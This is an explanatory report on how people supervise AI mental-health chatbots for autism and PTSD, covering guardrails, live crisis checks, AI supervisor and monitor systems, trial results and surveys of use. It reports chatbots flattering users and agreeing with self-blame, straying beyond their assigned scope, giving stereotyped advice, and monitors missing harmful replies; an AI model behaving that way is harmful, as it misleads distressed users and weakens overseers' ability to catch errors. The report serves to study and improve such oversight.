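# Human oversight of AI chatbots for mental-health support, including tools for autism and PTSD

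## What these chatbots are and where people supervise them

Mental-health chatbots are programs that people talk to for support. Human overseers decide in advance what a chatbot may say, check its replies during a conversation, read conversations afterwards, and step in when a reply does harm. Most of these chatbots now run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that writes a new reply to each message. Oversight is difficult mostly because nobody has read these replies before the user does.

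LLMs reached the general public with OpenAI's ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers and companies have since built chatbots that coach autistic people in conversation, help people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) examine painful beliefs, and support patients between therapy sessions. Many more people talk about their troubles with ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not design for counselling.

### Autism, PTSD and cognitive behavioural therapy

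Autism is a lifelong developmental condition. *Implementation of generative AI for the assessment and treatment of autism* (Sohn, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes it in clinical terms as involving "persistent deficits in social communication and social interaction" and restricted, repetitive patterns of behaviour. The paper cites a US estimate that 1 in 31 eight-year-olds is autistic.

PTSD develops after combat, sexual assault, a natural disaster or another threat to life. A person with PTSD may keep re-experiencing the event, avoid reminders of it, have more negative thoughts and feelings than before, and stay constantly on alert. Han, Mendu and colleagues (2024) report in *Assessing acceptance and feasibility of a conversational agent to support individuals* that symptoms usually appear within three months, though sometimes later, and that about 6% of Americans will have PTSD at some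 point.

PTSD is an illness, and treatment tries to reduce it, so people can judge a PTSD chatbot by whether symptoms fall. Autism is not an illness and has no equivalent symptom score to reduce. Support means help with particular things that an autistic person finds hard and wants help with, such as planning a day or working out what a colleague's message meant. Supervisors of an autism chatbot have to ask who decided that the behaviour it teaches is right, since a tool that rewards typical-sounding replies may teach users to hide their autism as readily as it teaches them to communicate. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took the title of their study of autistic ChatGPT users, *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, from a phrase that illustrates this problem.

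Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a family of talking therapies that work on the links between thoughts, feelings and behaviour. One of its core techniques is Socratic dialogue, in which the therapist asks questions that lead the patient to test an unrealistic or unhelpful belief. In PTSD, that belief is often some version of "it was my fault". Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users when it should question or correct them, is therefore a clinical fault. Even without endorsing the self-blame, a chatbot can do damage by sympathising warmly and leaving the belief unchanged.

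### Four kinds of tool

The older kind of chatbot is scripted. PTSDialogue, which Han and colleagues developed with clinical experts, is a "finite-state" program in which users choose from preset options at each step, and each choice leads to a prewritten branch. Its content comes from PTSD Coach, a self-help app from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Its six modules cover a symptom questionnaire, coping exercises, sources of help, education about PTSD, a record of past scores and a daily check-in. Users can pick a formal persona or a friendly one with emojis, but the substance of the messages stays the same.

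A clinician can read every sentence PTSDialogue can show, so most of the oversight happens before anyone uses it. Han and colleagues interviewed 12 people with PTSD, all of whom thought the tool could be beneficial. One said that choosing from the clear options in its fixed menus took "minimal effort and thinking", which helped in moments of distress. However, each participant tried only a prototype, during an interview of about an hour. The study is therefore evidence that people would accept PTSDialogue, but it can't show whether the tool relieves PTSD.

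Held, Pridgen and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Generative AI Tool (Socrates 2.0)*, argue that rule-based tools often feel unnatural compared with a human therapist, so they built Socrates 2.0 on LLMs. Developers of generative chatbots for one condition or one technique follow the same reasoning. The main example for autism is Noora, which coaches autistic people in empathetic replies. These developers cannot read every reply in advance, as they could with scripts, so they rely on guardrails, which are rules or separate checks that block, change or add to a chatbot's reply, or pause the conversation. The research base is still small. Sohn and colleagues searched five databases up to February 2025 and found only 10 studies that had tried any sort of generative AI in autism care, several of which did not involve chatbots.

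Other chatbots are tied to a treating therapist, as with the between-session coach from Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists. The therapist knows the patient and can decide whether the tool is suitable, set exercises and follow up. *The Digital Mirror* (2026), a paper on generative AI in therapy, proposes a shared space of this type for clients the therapist has carefully selected. The client records reflections after a session, and the therapist adds exercises and supervises throughout. The proposal includes high-risk cases where someone needs to watch for self-harm, which would require a great deal of the therapist's attention between appointments.

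People also use general-purpose chatbots for support, especially ChatGPT. Ma and colleagues analysed 3,984 social media posts by self-identified autistic users and found people using it to regulate their emotions and to take over planning and organising tasks they struggled with. In the interview study *Psychotherapists' Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy* (2026), one therapist described a client who asked ChatGPT what to do after an argument with a roommate. ChatGPT advised the client to apologise, and the therapist thought this helped the therapy. Many of the therapists interviewed were cautiously positive about such use when the client was already in treatment and the therapist could guide it.

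A chatbot's pleasant manner is a poor guide to the quality of its answers. One of the studies that Sohn and colleagues reviewed compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 239 real online queries about autism. Evaluators preferred the physicians' answers 47% of the time and ChatGPT's 35%. They rated the physicians higher for relevance, accuracy and usefulness, but ChatGPT higher for empathy.

### How many people use them

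Survey estimates of the share of people who use chatbots for mental or emotional support range from a tenth to a third, largely because the surveys differ in their questions and the groups they cover. The best figures for US adults come from KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, and Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Both organisations surveyed the general adult population within the same two weeks. KFF asked about mental-health information or advice, which includes looking up symptoms, while Pew asked about emotional support or advice. This difference probably explains much of the gap between their results. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) gives Pew's sample size.

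In *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), the policy research organisation RAND found that use had risen from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier. Chatbot use was now about as common as professional counselling, which 19.8% of the same age group reported receiving.

Ueda and colleagues (2026) report a much higher American figure in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, but they recruited from a commercial online panel and warn against treating the result as nationally representative. British figures are also high. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) counted companionship and social interaction as well as support, and only 8% of its respondents used AI in these ways weekly. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) give a percentage of regular LLM users, a narrower group than the public.

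| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF | 1,343 US adults, nationally representative, February–March 2026 | AI for mental-health information or advice in the past year | 16% (28% of those aged 18–29) |
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Ever using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| RAND | 1,009 US residents aged 12–21, nationally representative, November 2025 | Chatbot advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
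| Ueda and colleagues | 1,805 US adults aged 18–49 from a commercial panel, October 2025 | AI for mental-health concerns at least one day in a typical week | 35% |
| AISI | 2,028 people in the UK, matched to the census | AI for any emotional purpose in the past year | 33% |
| Enock and Margetts | People in the UK who use LLMs at least weekly | Personal and emotional support | 31% |

Much of this use happens without the knowledge of anyone who could help. In RAND's survey, 63% of the young users had told nobody about it. About 92% called the advice somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers caution that this may partly reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter users. Of the 234 adults who told KFF that they had used AI for mental health, 42% later followed up with a mental-health professional. Because the group is so small, the margin of error is plus or minus 8 percentage points.

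Ueda and colleagues classed 5.5% of respondents in their panel survey as heavy chatbot users, though this is not an estimate of the national rate. People who had thought about suicide in the past year had about 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users. Because the researchers surveyed people only once, the results cannot show whether chatbots made anyone worse or whether people in distress sought them out. Either way, the longest conversations may well involve the users at greatest risk, which matters for planning oversight.

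People use chatbots for mental-health support despite public doubts about whether they help. In a survey of 3,488 US adults reported in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), 36% thought chatbots did more to hurt than help people who use them for depression, 17% thought they did more to help, and a third were not sure.

### Where a person can stand

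*Generative artificial intelligence in posttraumatic stress disorder treatment* (Held, Stade and colleagues, 2025) describes five uses of AI in PTSD care: two tools that train therapists, one that automatically rates how well therapists deliver a treatment, and two that give therapy to patients. The paper groups these tools by function, but grouping them by where a person can supervise is more useful for oversight. A training tool reaches patients only through a therapist, whereas a therapy tool talks to patients directly, so people have to supervise it alongside the conversation or behind the scenes.

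TherapyTrainer, from a Stanford group that includes two of the same researchers, is an example of the training arrangement. It teaches therapists written exposure therapy, a short PTSD treatment in which patients write about the traumatic event under a therapist's guidance. There are too few expert consultants to teach all the therapists who want to learn it. According to Stanford HAI's *To Practice PTSD Treatment, Therapists Are Using AI Patients* (2025), the learner conducts five mock sessions with an AI patient, either a combat veteran in his thirties or a middle-aged woman with a history of sexual trauma and partner violence. An AI consultant then reviews the conversation and comments on the learner's technique. The AI patient and the consultant both run on OpenAI's GPT models and follow instructions that the team wrote using training materials and advice from experts in the method.

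Patients never read what TherapyTrainer writes. This is close to a human-in-the-loop arrangement, in which a person approves or reads every output, and it looks like the safest of the five uses. In testing, though, the AI consultant mistakenly suggested that therapists tell distressed patients to use deep breathing. Written exposure therapy teaches nearly the opposite, that distress fades by itself over time if the patient doesn't avoid it or use coping strategies to reduce it. Elizabeth Stade, the lead researcher, thinks the suggestion came from the model's broad training on internet text, where deep breathing is standard advice for anxiety.

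Clinicians noticed the problem and reported it, but the tool is intended for therapists still learning the method, who could easily have missed it. Having a person between the AI and the patient protects the patient only from mistakes that person knows enough to catch.

The tests were small. *TherapyTrainer* (Stade, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2025) involved 4 clinicians and experts, then 14 therapists who had just attended a workshop, then 6 more. The workshop group found the AI patients realistic and felt better prepared, but this doesn't show that they treated patients better. The planned randomised trial should be far more informative because it will compare the AI consultant with a real psychologist and look at patients' outcomes.

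With the automated rater, a human conducts the therapy and the AI assesses its fidelity, meaning how closely the therapist keeps to the treatment as its designers intended. Clinics seldom measure fidelity in routine care because, as *A Novel Approach to the Assessment of Fidelity* explains, they lack methods that are both valid and cheap enough to use widely. Developers can apply the same technique to chatbots by using an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's conversations against a written standard. This lets a small team examine far more conversations than its members could read, but people still have to write the standard and check the judge's scores against those of experienced clinicians.

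In therapy tools, the patient talks directly to the AI. A clinician can follow the conversation live or receive an alert, and intervene before it ends. A reviewer who reads the record later can correct the system for future patients, but too late to change that conversation. Reading every message is feasible in a small study but not for a product with a million users, so larger services tend towards human-on-the-loop oversight, in which software checks everything and people review flagged and sampled cases and correct the system.

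Either arrangement needs a way to escalate, or pass a conversation or user from the chatbot to a person or a crisis service. The weakest version is a telephone number on the screen. PTSDialogue displays helpline numbers and leaves the user to call.

### Who can hold responsibility

The developer has the most direct control, since it chooses the model, writes its instructions, sets the guardrails and usually holds the conversation records. Often two organisations share this role. For example, OpenAI made the models that TherapyTrainer uses and the Stanford team wrote the instructions, so the Stanford team had to fix the deep-breathing error even though it stemmed from OpenAI's training data.

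A treating clinician can judge whether a patient should use a chatbot and notice when that patient gets worse, but only if the clinician knows about the chatbot and has time to look. Stanford HAI's *New Center to Drive AI Innovation in PTSD Treatment* (2025) describes a research centre with $11.5 million in federal funding that is developing tools, including one to support PTSD patients as they practise between sessions. Its co-director Johannes Eichstaedt said LLMs "are not ready to act as stand-alone therapists", and the centre intends its tools to assist therapists and patients without replacing human therapy.

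An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, must also approve research on people. Penn State's board approved the PTSDialogue interviews, and a board would have to approve any trial of a generative chatbot such as Therabot. The board's authority covers only the study. Regulators set the rules for chatbots sold commercially, and they have only begun to do so. In August 2025, Illinois became the first US state to pass a statute that explicitly defines and regulates AI in psychotherapy services.

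When someone confides in ChatGPT on their own, no ethics board oversees the conversation, and usually no clinician knows about it. Oversight is left to the developer, which must follow whatever the law requires and relies on limits it set before the conversation began.

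## Setting limits on what the chatbot may say

Before anyone uses a chatbot, its developer chooses the job it will do and the topics it will refuse to discuss. The developer also decides which sentences people will write in advance, which ones the model will write during the conversation, and who has to approve each. Because an LLM writes most of its wording during the conversation, the developer has to limit that wording indirectly.

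The easiest limit to set is an instruction to the model. Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *It's the only thing I can trust*, told a GPT-4 chatbot to answer only questions about workplace communication and to redirect users who asked about anything else. Four of the 11 autistic people who tried it still got help with other work tasks, such as thinking up topics for a presentation. They were pleasantly surprised, and no harm came of it. The same lapse would matter much more if the forbidden topic were dangerous. Grow Therapy, for example, bars its between-session coach from guiding users through trauma processing, or working through the memory of a traumatic event.

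A firmer limit is to build the program so that users cannot start an unwanted conversation, as Stanford's researchers did with Noora.

### Noora's fixed and generated text

Noora coaches autistic people in one narrow skill, replying when someone shares good or bad news. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*, by Koegel, Ponder and colleagues, describes its short exercises. The program reads out a statement such as "My current job is too stressful", and the user marks it as positive, neutral or negative, then types or speaks a reply. If the reply is "Well mine isn't", Noora explains that it may seem uncaring and suggests a reply that offers sympathy and asks whether the speaker is looking for a new job. If the reply is good, Noora gives praise, shows confetti and moves on to the next statement.

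The researchers and GPT-4 share the writing.

| What the user sees | Who writes it | Who approves it first |
|---|---|---|
| Opening statement (about 330 in the pool) | Researchers, with help from an LLM | Several members of the research team |
| Sample answer after a weak reply | Researchers | The research team |
| Verdict on the user's reply | GPT-4, live | Nobody |
| Comment explaining the verdict | GPT-4, live | Nobody |

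Koegel and colleagues left the grading to GPT-4 because there are many good ways to show empathy, and a fixed answer key would reject most of them. They guided it with instructions and worked examples, which they made by having an LLM imitate users with different personalities, selecting the replies that were hardest to judge, and writing the feedback they wanted for each. GPT-4 imitates these examples, but nobody approves what it then writes. The program never improvised its opening statements, but it had "freer rein" when responding to users, according to Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* (2025).

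This split deals well with some risks. The model can't invent a disturbing scenario or put bad advice into a sample answer. Users can't choose the subject or keep chatting, which matters because Koegel and colleagues worried that autistic adults might trust a chatbot too much, treat it as a friend and become more isolated.

The live grading is the weak point. Two raters checked 300 of the 3,988 user replies from the trial and agreed with Noora's verdict on 85% of them. They judged 95% of Noora's written comments relevant and reasonable, and none toxic. One user answered Noora's statement about feeling stressed with "Sorry to hear that. Me too." Both raters accepted this reply, but Noora rejected it for turning attention to the user. Noora also sometimes rejected kind replies because of grammatical slips.

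Noora was probably less accurate when it rejected a reply than the overall figure of 85% suggests. The raters' sample was split as evenly as possible between accepted and rejected replies. Koegel and colleagues don't say how many of the disagreements were over rejected replies, but both of their examples are good replies that Noora rejected, and they acknowledge that it was stricter than a clinician would be. If nearly all of the 45 or so disagreements were of this kind, about three in ten of the rejections in the sample were wrong. A user who came to Noora because they were unsure what to say would have trouble recognizing a wrong rejection. A developer could reduce the harm by showing the sample answer as another option, without marking the user's own reply as a failure.

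The reply box is another gap because users can type anything into it, including something about their own distress. Koegel and colleagues describe a live filter for toxic language but no way to connect a user in trouble with a person. The researchers also did not contact participants between their first session and the end of the roughly four weeks of practice.

Approving text in advance also works only if the program shows the approved text. Because of a technical fault, the first ten people assigned to use Noora in the trial saw some statements that did not call for empathy. The researchers fixed the fault and replaced all ten participants. Supervisors of such tools need to check what users saw as well as what the team approved.

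### What the Noora trials found

The main trial involved 30 autistic people aged 11 to 35. All could hold a conversation, but in an initial test they gave an appropriate empathetic reply no more than 60% of the time. Fifteen used Noora for about four weeks, with a target of ten exercises a day, five days a week. The other fifteen stayed on a waiting list.

The researchers tested both groups before and after in a 20-minute video call with an autism specialist, who mentioned at least three pieces of bad news and two of good news in ordinary conversation. "Oh no!" counted as an appropriate response to hearing about someone's terrible day, but "Uh huh" did not. This was a better test than the users' scores inside the app because it showed whether the skill carried over to a conversation with a person.

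Appropriate replies rose from 16.67% to 50.94% in the Noora group and from 28.87% to 31.40% in the waitlist group. The difference in improvement was statistically significant, and the specialist did not know which group the participant was in for 28 of the 30 final conversations. Four weeks of practice probably helped these people give the kind of reply the researchers were looking for.

The size of the benefit is less certain. Koegel and colleagues give the Noora group's average improvement as 37.67 percentage points, which Stanford HAI rounds to 38%. But the before and after averages differ by only 34.27 points, and the two figures should match because everyone completed both tests. The Noora group also started about 12 points lower, so it had more room to improve, and some of its low scores may have risen on a second test anyway. The researchers also matched the ten replacements to people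 already in the control group, apparently without tossing the coin again, so chance may not have decided who made up two-thirds of the Noora group.

A waiting list is also a weak comparison. The trial shows that Noora did better than no training, but not that it did as well as a human coach, or even a printed list of the same 330 statements with sample answers. Results varied widely between users, and about a third improved only slightly.

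A later study followed three autistic interns, aged 19 to 22, at a hospital. Dolan (2026), in *Stanford scientists’ AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show*, reports that they used Noora before or after their shifts three days a week. Their job coaches made unprompted remarks, such as mentioning a mistake at work, and recorded how the interns answered. The researchers had each intern start using Noora at a different time. If each one improved only after starting, Noora is a more likely explanation than an event that affected all three at once.

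According to Dolan, the first intern's appropriate replies rose from about 50% to between 75% and 100%. The second intern rose from an average of about 29% to steadily high scores. The third eventually reached 90%, but his marked improvement came once the researchers let him dictate his answers, so dictation may have mattered as much as the coaching for him. Unlike the first trial, this study took place in a real workplace. Three people are too few to show how often Noora would work for others, and the coaches who made the remarks also recorded the responses.

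### Limbic Care and the therapist's choice of exercise

All Noora users draw on the same pool of statements. In Limbic Care, an app for people in therapy, clinical experts write the exercises and educational material, and each patient's own therapist chooses which to assign. GPT-4 then guides the patient through the assignment in conversation, within guardrails meant to keep it on the task. Habicht, Dina and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement*, studied the app in five UK National Health Service (NHS) talking-therapy services, where patients were attending group CBT online.

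The therapist therefore approves an activity, such as reframing a negative thought, but not the wording GPT-4 uses to conduct it. This leaves much more of the wording open than Noora does. Unlike Noora, it also lets a therapist withhold an exercise that suits most patients but would be wrong for a particular one. The arrangement works only if the therapist chooses well and the model keeps to the chosen activity.

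The services offered the app to all 244 patients in the study. Among the 150 who used it, the dropout rate was 23 percentage points lower and the recovery rate 25 points higher than among the 94 who kept to ordinary worksheets. Recovery meant that symptoms had fallen below the threshold for a clinical case.

These are large differences, but the patients chose their own group. Someone who downloads an extra app to do their therapy homework is probably more motivated than someone who doesn't, and motivated patients tend to attend more sessions and get better. Habicht and colleagues adjusted for symptoms at the start, sex and sexual orientation, but they had no measure of motivation. The developers also ran the study. A randomized trial would be much more convincing.

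Among patients who used both interactive exercises and educational reading, those who did more exercises relative to reading tended to do better. In the exercises, patients work through their own problems with the model, so the part of the app whose wording therapists can least approve in advance may also be the most useful. The correlations were weak, though, and could again reflect patients' motivation.

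Limits can also annoy people. Habicht and colleagues recruited 113 people with symptoms of anxiety or depression, separately from the patients, to try the app. Three complained that its guardrails restricted them. The guardrails are probably worth this small amount of annoyance. The patient study measured attendance and symptoms, not how reliably the guardrails kept GPT-4 to the assigned exercise.

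### Who decides what good advice is

How well approval works depends on the approver's idea of a good answer. For Limbic Care, clinicians can refer to established CBT methods, but no equivalent manual exists for how an autistic person should talk to a colleague. Jang and colleagues found that users and experts can disagree sharply about this.

A study at Carnegie Mellon University is now mainly of historical interest because it used the GPT-4 of 2023. Each of the 11 autistic participants asked two chatbots their own questions about work. One ran on GPT-4, and the other was secretly a graduate student whom a specialist had advised on how to support neurodivergent colleagues. In the first six sessions, a researcher read each GPT-4 reply before the participant saw it, and replies took 165 seconds on average to appear.

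Nine of the 11 participants preferred GPT-4. They rated its helpfulness at 5.75 out of 7, against 4.2 for the student, and felt it understood them better. Many of their reasons were not about the advice itself. They liked the numbered lists, quick answers and privacy, and one found the chatbot "awfully earnest" in a way that people seldom were. Seven participants were annoyed that the student often asked questions to learn more about the situation. Several had no one else to ask for help, because their managers had offered little or their families had reacted hurtfully.

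A counsellor who runs a job-training programme for autistic students then read the conversations. She thought some of the advice was excellent, including a suggestion to keep written records during a conflict with a supervisor. But she found that GPT-4 often answered as if the user weren't autistic. It told people to "be approachable" without explaining how, and the usual explanation includes eye contact, which many autistic people find hard. It also tended to answer as if things would go well. Its advice on asking a supervisor for adjustments included no plan for a refusal. Carnegie Mellon University's *People with Autism Turn to ChatGPT for Advice on Workplace Issues* gives another example, in which the chatbot advised a user who wanted to make friends to walk up to people and start talking.

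The counsellor was only one expert, and her job is to help people fit into workplaces as they are. But her objections were practical, and users could not easily have raised them because they had not yet tried the advice. A developer who approves answers on user ratings alone may miss such problems, and may remove the follow-up questions that tailor advice to the person.

To reduce unsuitable advice, a chatbot could adapt once it knows that the user is autistic. Only two participants in the Carnegie Mellon study mentioned being autistic, and the unsuitable advice then became less common but didn't stop. More recent evidence suggests that adaptation also creates a problem of its own. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) collected 345,000 replies from six LLMs to questions with two possible answers. In one question, a tired user asks whether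 to accept an invitation to drinks with colleagues or politely decline.

The researchers built the questions around 12 common stereotypes of autistic people. They first checked that a model gave different advice to a user who claimed the stereotyped trait, such as poor social skills, than to one who claimed the opposite. Then they had the user mention only being autistic. If the advice shifted in the same direction as it had for the stereotyped trait, the model was treating "autistic" as though it meant having that trait.

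Most of the models stereotyped autistic people as introverted, dangerous, obsessive and uninterested in romance. When users said they were autistic, the models more often advised them to skip social events, avoid confrontation, stick to what they knew and stay away from dating. Of the 11 autistic people whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed, some found the cautious advice affirming, while others found it infantilising and worried that it would discourage vulnerable people from meeting their social needs.

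A model that ignores autism may push users into situations that don't suit them, while one that takes it into account may steer them away from ordinary life. An instruction to "tailor advice to autistic users" does not settle how to weigh these risks. Developers can at least run the same comparison before launch, asking each question with and without the user's autism disclosure, and have autistic people judge whether the differences are welcome. Wohn and colleagues tested small or older models such as GPT-4o-mini, so developers would need to repeat the test on their product's current model.

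### The dispute over teaching non-autistic norms

Some autistic people object to the idea of Noora, even if it grades replies well. *Noora*, a post on the blog Autism Answers Back, argues that the program defines empathy as a set of non-autistic conversational signals and trains autistic people to produce them, which the blogger calls "teaching mimicry". The trial measured whether participants gave the expected replies, but not whether they enjoyed conversations more, felt less lonely or felt better understood.

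This objection rests on the "double empathy problem", the idea that when autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, each is failing to understand the other. If so, training only the autistic person leaves all the work to them. Autistic people already do much of this work. Ma and colleagues found them using ChatGPT as a translator, both to understand non-autistic people and to make their own messages acceptable to them. Such training may also harm health. Wohn and colleagues cite research linking masking, or hiding autistic traits, with serious harm to mental health, and the Noora trial did not measure masking.

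Koegel and colleagues reply that the users asked for this help. Of 53 people, 51 said they wanted to get better at socialising, and the trial included only those who had substantial difficulty with empathetic replies. The researchers say they support accepting autistic people as they are, but that many still want to improve their social communication. They also point out that Noora accepts many different replies. Before the trial, 20 autistic adolescents and adults tried the program, and the team refined the feedback and added the confetti in response.

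This is a good answer to anyone who thinks such a tool shouldn't exist. An autistic adult who wants to get on better with colleagues is entitled to practise, and refusing to help would itself be condescending. The answer is weaker when the user is an 11-year-old whose parents signed the consent form. It also leaves open who should write the sample answers. The autistic testers influenced how Noora worked, but the research team wrote the answers that counted as correct. GPT-4 did the live grading and applied a narrower standard than the researchers' own, as its rejection of "Me too" shows.

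The trial's data support part of the blogger's complaint. Participants identified whether a statement was positive, negative or neutral about 93% of the time, so most could already recognise the feeling but had trouble putting a response into words. A headline about "teaching empathy" to autistic people is therefore an overstatement. The blogger suggests having autistic people write sample answers and letting users choose which style to practise. Noora could easily accommodate this because its sample answers are already fixed text that people write and approve.

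The wider record on consulting autistic people is poor. Carnegie Mellon University describes a review of 142 papers published between 2016 and 2022 on robots intended to help autistic people. Of those papers, 90% did not include autistic people's perspectives.

### NeuroBridge and training the other side

*NeuroBridge* (Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that trains non-autistic people, whereas such chatbots usually train autistic people. The user chats about a subject of their choice with an AI character who communicates directly and literally, as many autistic people do. Each time the user writes a message, the system offers three versions and the user picks one to send. For example, "Is there a way to speed up a vision model?" is ambiguous because a literal reader might just answer yes. If the user sends it, the character asks what they meant, and a separate panel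 explains the confusion and suggests clearer wording. Other exercises cover figures of speech, emojis and remarks that come across as blunt.

Three autistic students advised the team at three stages of development. They went through every type of exercise at least twice and confirmed which of the three messages could cause misunderstanding, so they had a say in what counted as a correct answer. At their suggestion, the character also asks "Do you mean X or Y?" instead of guessing when a message is unclear.

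The team also set an unusual limit by not mentioning autism in the model's instructions. They feared the word would trigger the model's stereotypes, so they gave it sample messages and feedback to imitate instead. The audit by Wohn and colleagues suggests this was a sensible precaution.

Twelve non-autistic people at Tufts University tried NeuroBridge. They generally agreed that it had helped them recognise differences in communication, scoring it 5.83 out of 7 on average, and several were surprised by how their own messages could be read. However, some came away with a lower opinion of autistic people. One thought the character's comprehension seemed "a bit below average" because it took common metaphors literally. On average, participants also still agreed that social skills training, the usual approach, can benefit autistic people.

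NeuroBridge has the same basic weakness as Noora, because its advisers approved the design and a sample of conversations, but the model wrote new messages for every user. In one conversation the character offered to talk about its interesting experiences, then said they weren't interesting and asked why the user wanted to know. Some of the emojis it suggested made no sense to participants. Most participants still thought the portrayal of autism was accurate, including people who knew little about autism and had no way to tell. Haroon and colleagues see this as a warning that users may readily accept an AI's false portrayal of disabled people.

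The study measured only what participants thought and said during one session of about 90 minutes. A stronger test would have autistic people talk with users before and after the training, without knowing which conversation came after it, and say whether they found either conversation easier.

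## Checking replies while a conversation is under way

Even within limits set in advance, an LLM words most of its own replies, so some developers also check messages during the conversation. A person can do this in a small study, as in the early Carnegie Mellon sessions, but it slows the conversation. Larger services use software instead, though people still decide what it should look for, what it does when it finds something, and whether anyone is told.

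### How a live check works

What a live check can find depends on what it reads. The simplest checks read only the user's latest message, which is fast but misses danger that emerges over several messages. Others read the whole conversation so far, or the reply the chatbot has just drafted. Software that reads only the user's messages may detect that someone is suicidal, but not that the chatbot is about to recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine.

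The check then returns either a yes or no or one of several categories. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) sorts messages into six kinds of crisis: thoughts of suicide, self-harm, acute anxiety, thoughts of violence, drug or alcohol problems (including withdrawal), and dangerous risk-taking. A seventh label covers messages that suggest no crisis. Some systems decide in two stages. A small, fast model flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower model rereads only the flagged messages and dismisses false alarms. Most messages never reach the slower model, so most users don't have to wait for it.

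Finally, the check acts, and its timing determines how much it can prevent. Before the chatbot writes a reply, the check can give the model extra instructions, or skip the model and show prewritten text. After the chatbot drafts a reply, the check can block the draft, replace it or add a line to it. After the user has read the reply, the check can only steer the next one, display a crisis number or alert a person.

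*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies, which include examples of several of these designs. One system bypassed ChatGPT whenever a user raised suicide or self-harm and showed fixed text with crisis lines. Another, Clare R, filtered users' messages and the chatbot's replies, and deliberately over-flagged both for people to review. But only a minority of the chatbots had layers like these, and human oversight during use was limited. Recorded failures include chatbots failing to detect users' suicidal thoughts.

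Chatbots already on the market use live checks too, including Grow Therapy's between-session coach and Ash, a mental-health chatbot from the US company Slingshot AI. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the company, describes Ash's check, which runs alongside the chatbot. A fast model flags possible suicide or self-harm risk. If a slower LLM confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's output more closely for up to five turns. The banner doesn't interrupt the chatbot, which can continue an ordinary conversation with someone who has mentioned, say, a suicidal period many years ago.

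### Socrates 2.0 and its AI supervisor

Held and colleagues built Socrates 2.0 at the Road Home Program, a centre for veterans and their families at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago. The user types a distressing belief, such as "If I had dressed differently, I would not have been assaulted", and Socrates 2.0 responds with Socratic questions.

The first version, Socrates 1.0, used a single LLM. It gave long-winded answers, drifted off its task as conversations grew longer and got stuck in loops. It also couldn't detect when a belief had changed enough to stop. According to Rush's *A New Era in Mental Health Care Innovation*, the team noticed that psychologists in training also sometimes cling to one question and that the usual remedy is supervision, so they decided to give the chatbot a supervisor.

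Socrates 2.0 has three agents, which all run on OpenAI's GPT-4o but follow different instructions. The user sees only the AI therapist. An AI supervisor reads the dialogue and sends the therapist suggestions. An AI rater estimates how strongly the user still holds the belief being discussed, which helps the therapist decide whether to try different questions or finish. In one example, the supervisor made three suggestions and the therapist's next message followed the first.

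The therapist takes about 2.1 seconds to reply, and the supervisor takes about 7.7 seconds to comment. To keep the conversation moving, the program shows each reply without waiting for the supervisor's comment. The supervisor can therefore improve later replies, but it can't stop a bad one from reaching the user.

Before giving the tool to study participants, the team tested it with more than 500 scenarios meant to provoke harmful replies, including encouragement of self-harm, racist and sexist remarks, and flirting. Harmful replies appeared in fewer than 1% of cases, a low rate for tests designed to provoke them, and the supervisor usually corrected the conversation within 3 to 4 exchanges. But conversations in the team's later study averaged about 10 exchanges, so a correction could take up a third of a typical conversation, and a distressed user might read several harmful messages before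 it was complete. Correcting the conversation also doesn't show whether those messages harmed the user. Someone would have to contact the user to find out.

Another weakness is that the therapist and the supervisor both run on GPT-4o. If the model tends to accept a user's self-blame too readily, the supervisor may fail to flag this when the therapist does it. Giving them separate instructions reduces this risk but probably doesn't remove it. An AI meant to correct mistakes can also make them, as TherapyTrainer's deep-breathing advice showed.

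A group at Rush, including members of the Socrates team, has since built an independent monitor called ASTRA, which runs on GPT-5 and reads whole conversations. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of ASTRA on 100 fictional transcripts written by clinicians. ASTRA found every transcript in which the user showed signs of self-harm, even subtle ones, but only 74% of those in which the AI therapist responded badly to such signs. Both figures matter to anyone buying a monitor, because one that reliably spots users in danger may still miss dangerous replies. ASTRA has so far assessed only finished, fictional conversations, and its developers don't consider it ready for real use.

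Nobody at Rush watched conversations live in the feasibility study. Held and colleagues told participants that the research team did not actively monitor the tool and told them to seek help elsewhere in a crisis. Crisis numbers stayed on the screen throughout. The AI supervisor gave feedback to the AI therapist, but the protocol describes no alert from the supervisor to a person.

### What the 61-person study can show about PTSD

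In *AI-Facilitated Cognitive Reappraisal via Socrates 2.0*, Held, Pridgen and colleagues (2025) gave 61 adults free access to Socrates 2.0 for four weeks. Participants used it about seven times on average, and most liked it. Scores fell on brief questionnaires for depression, social anxiety, obsessive-compulsive symptoms and PTSD.

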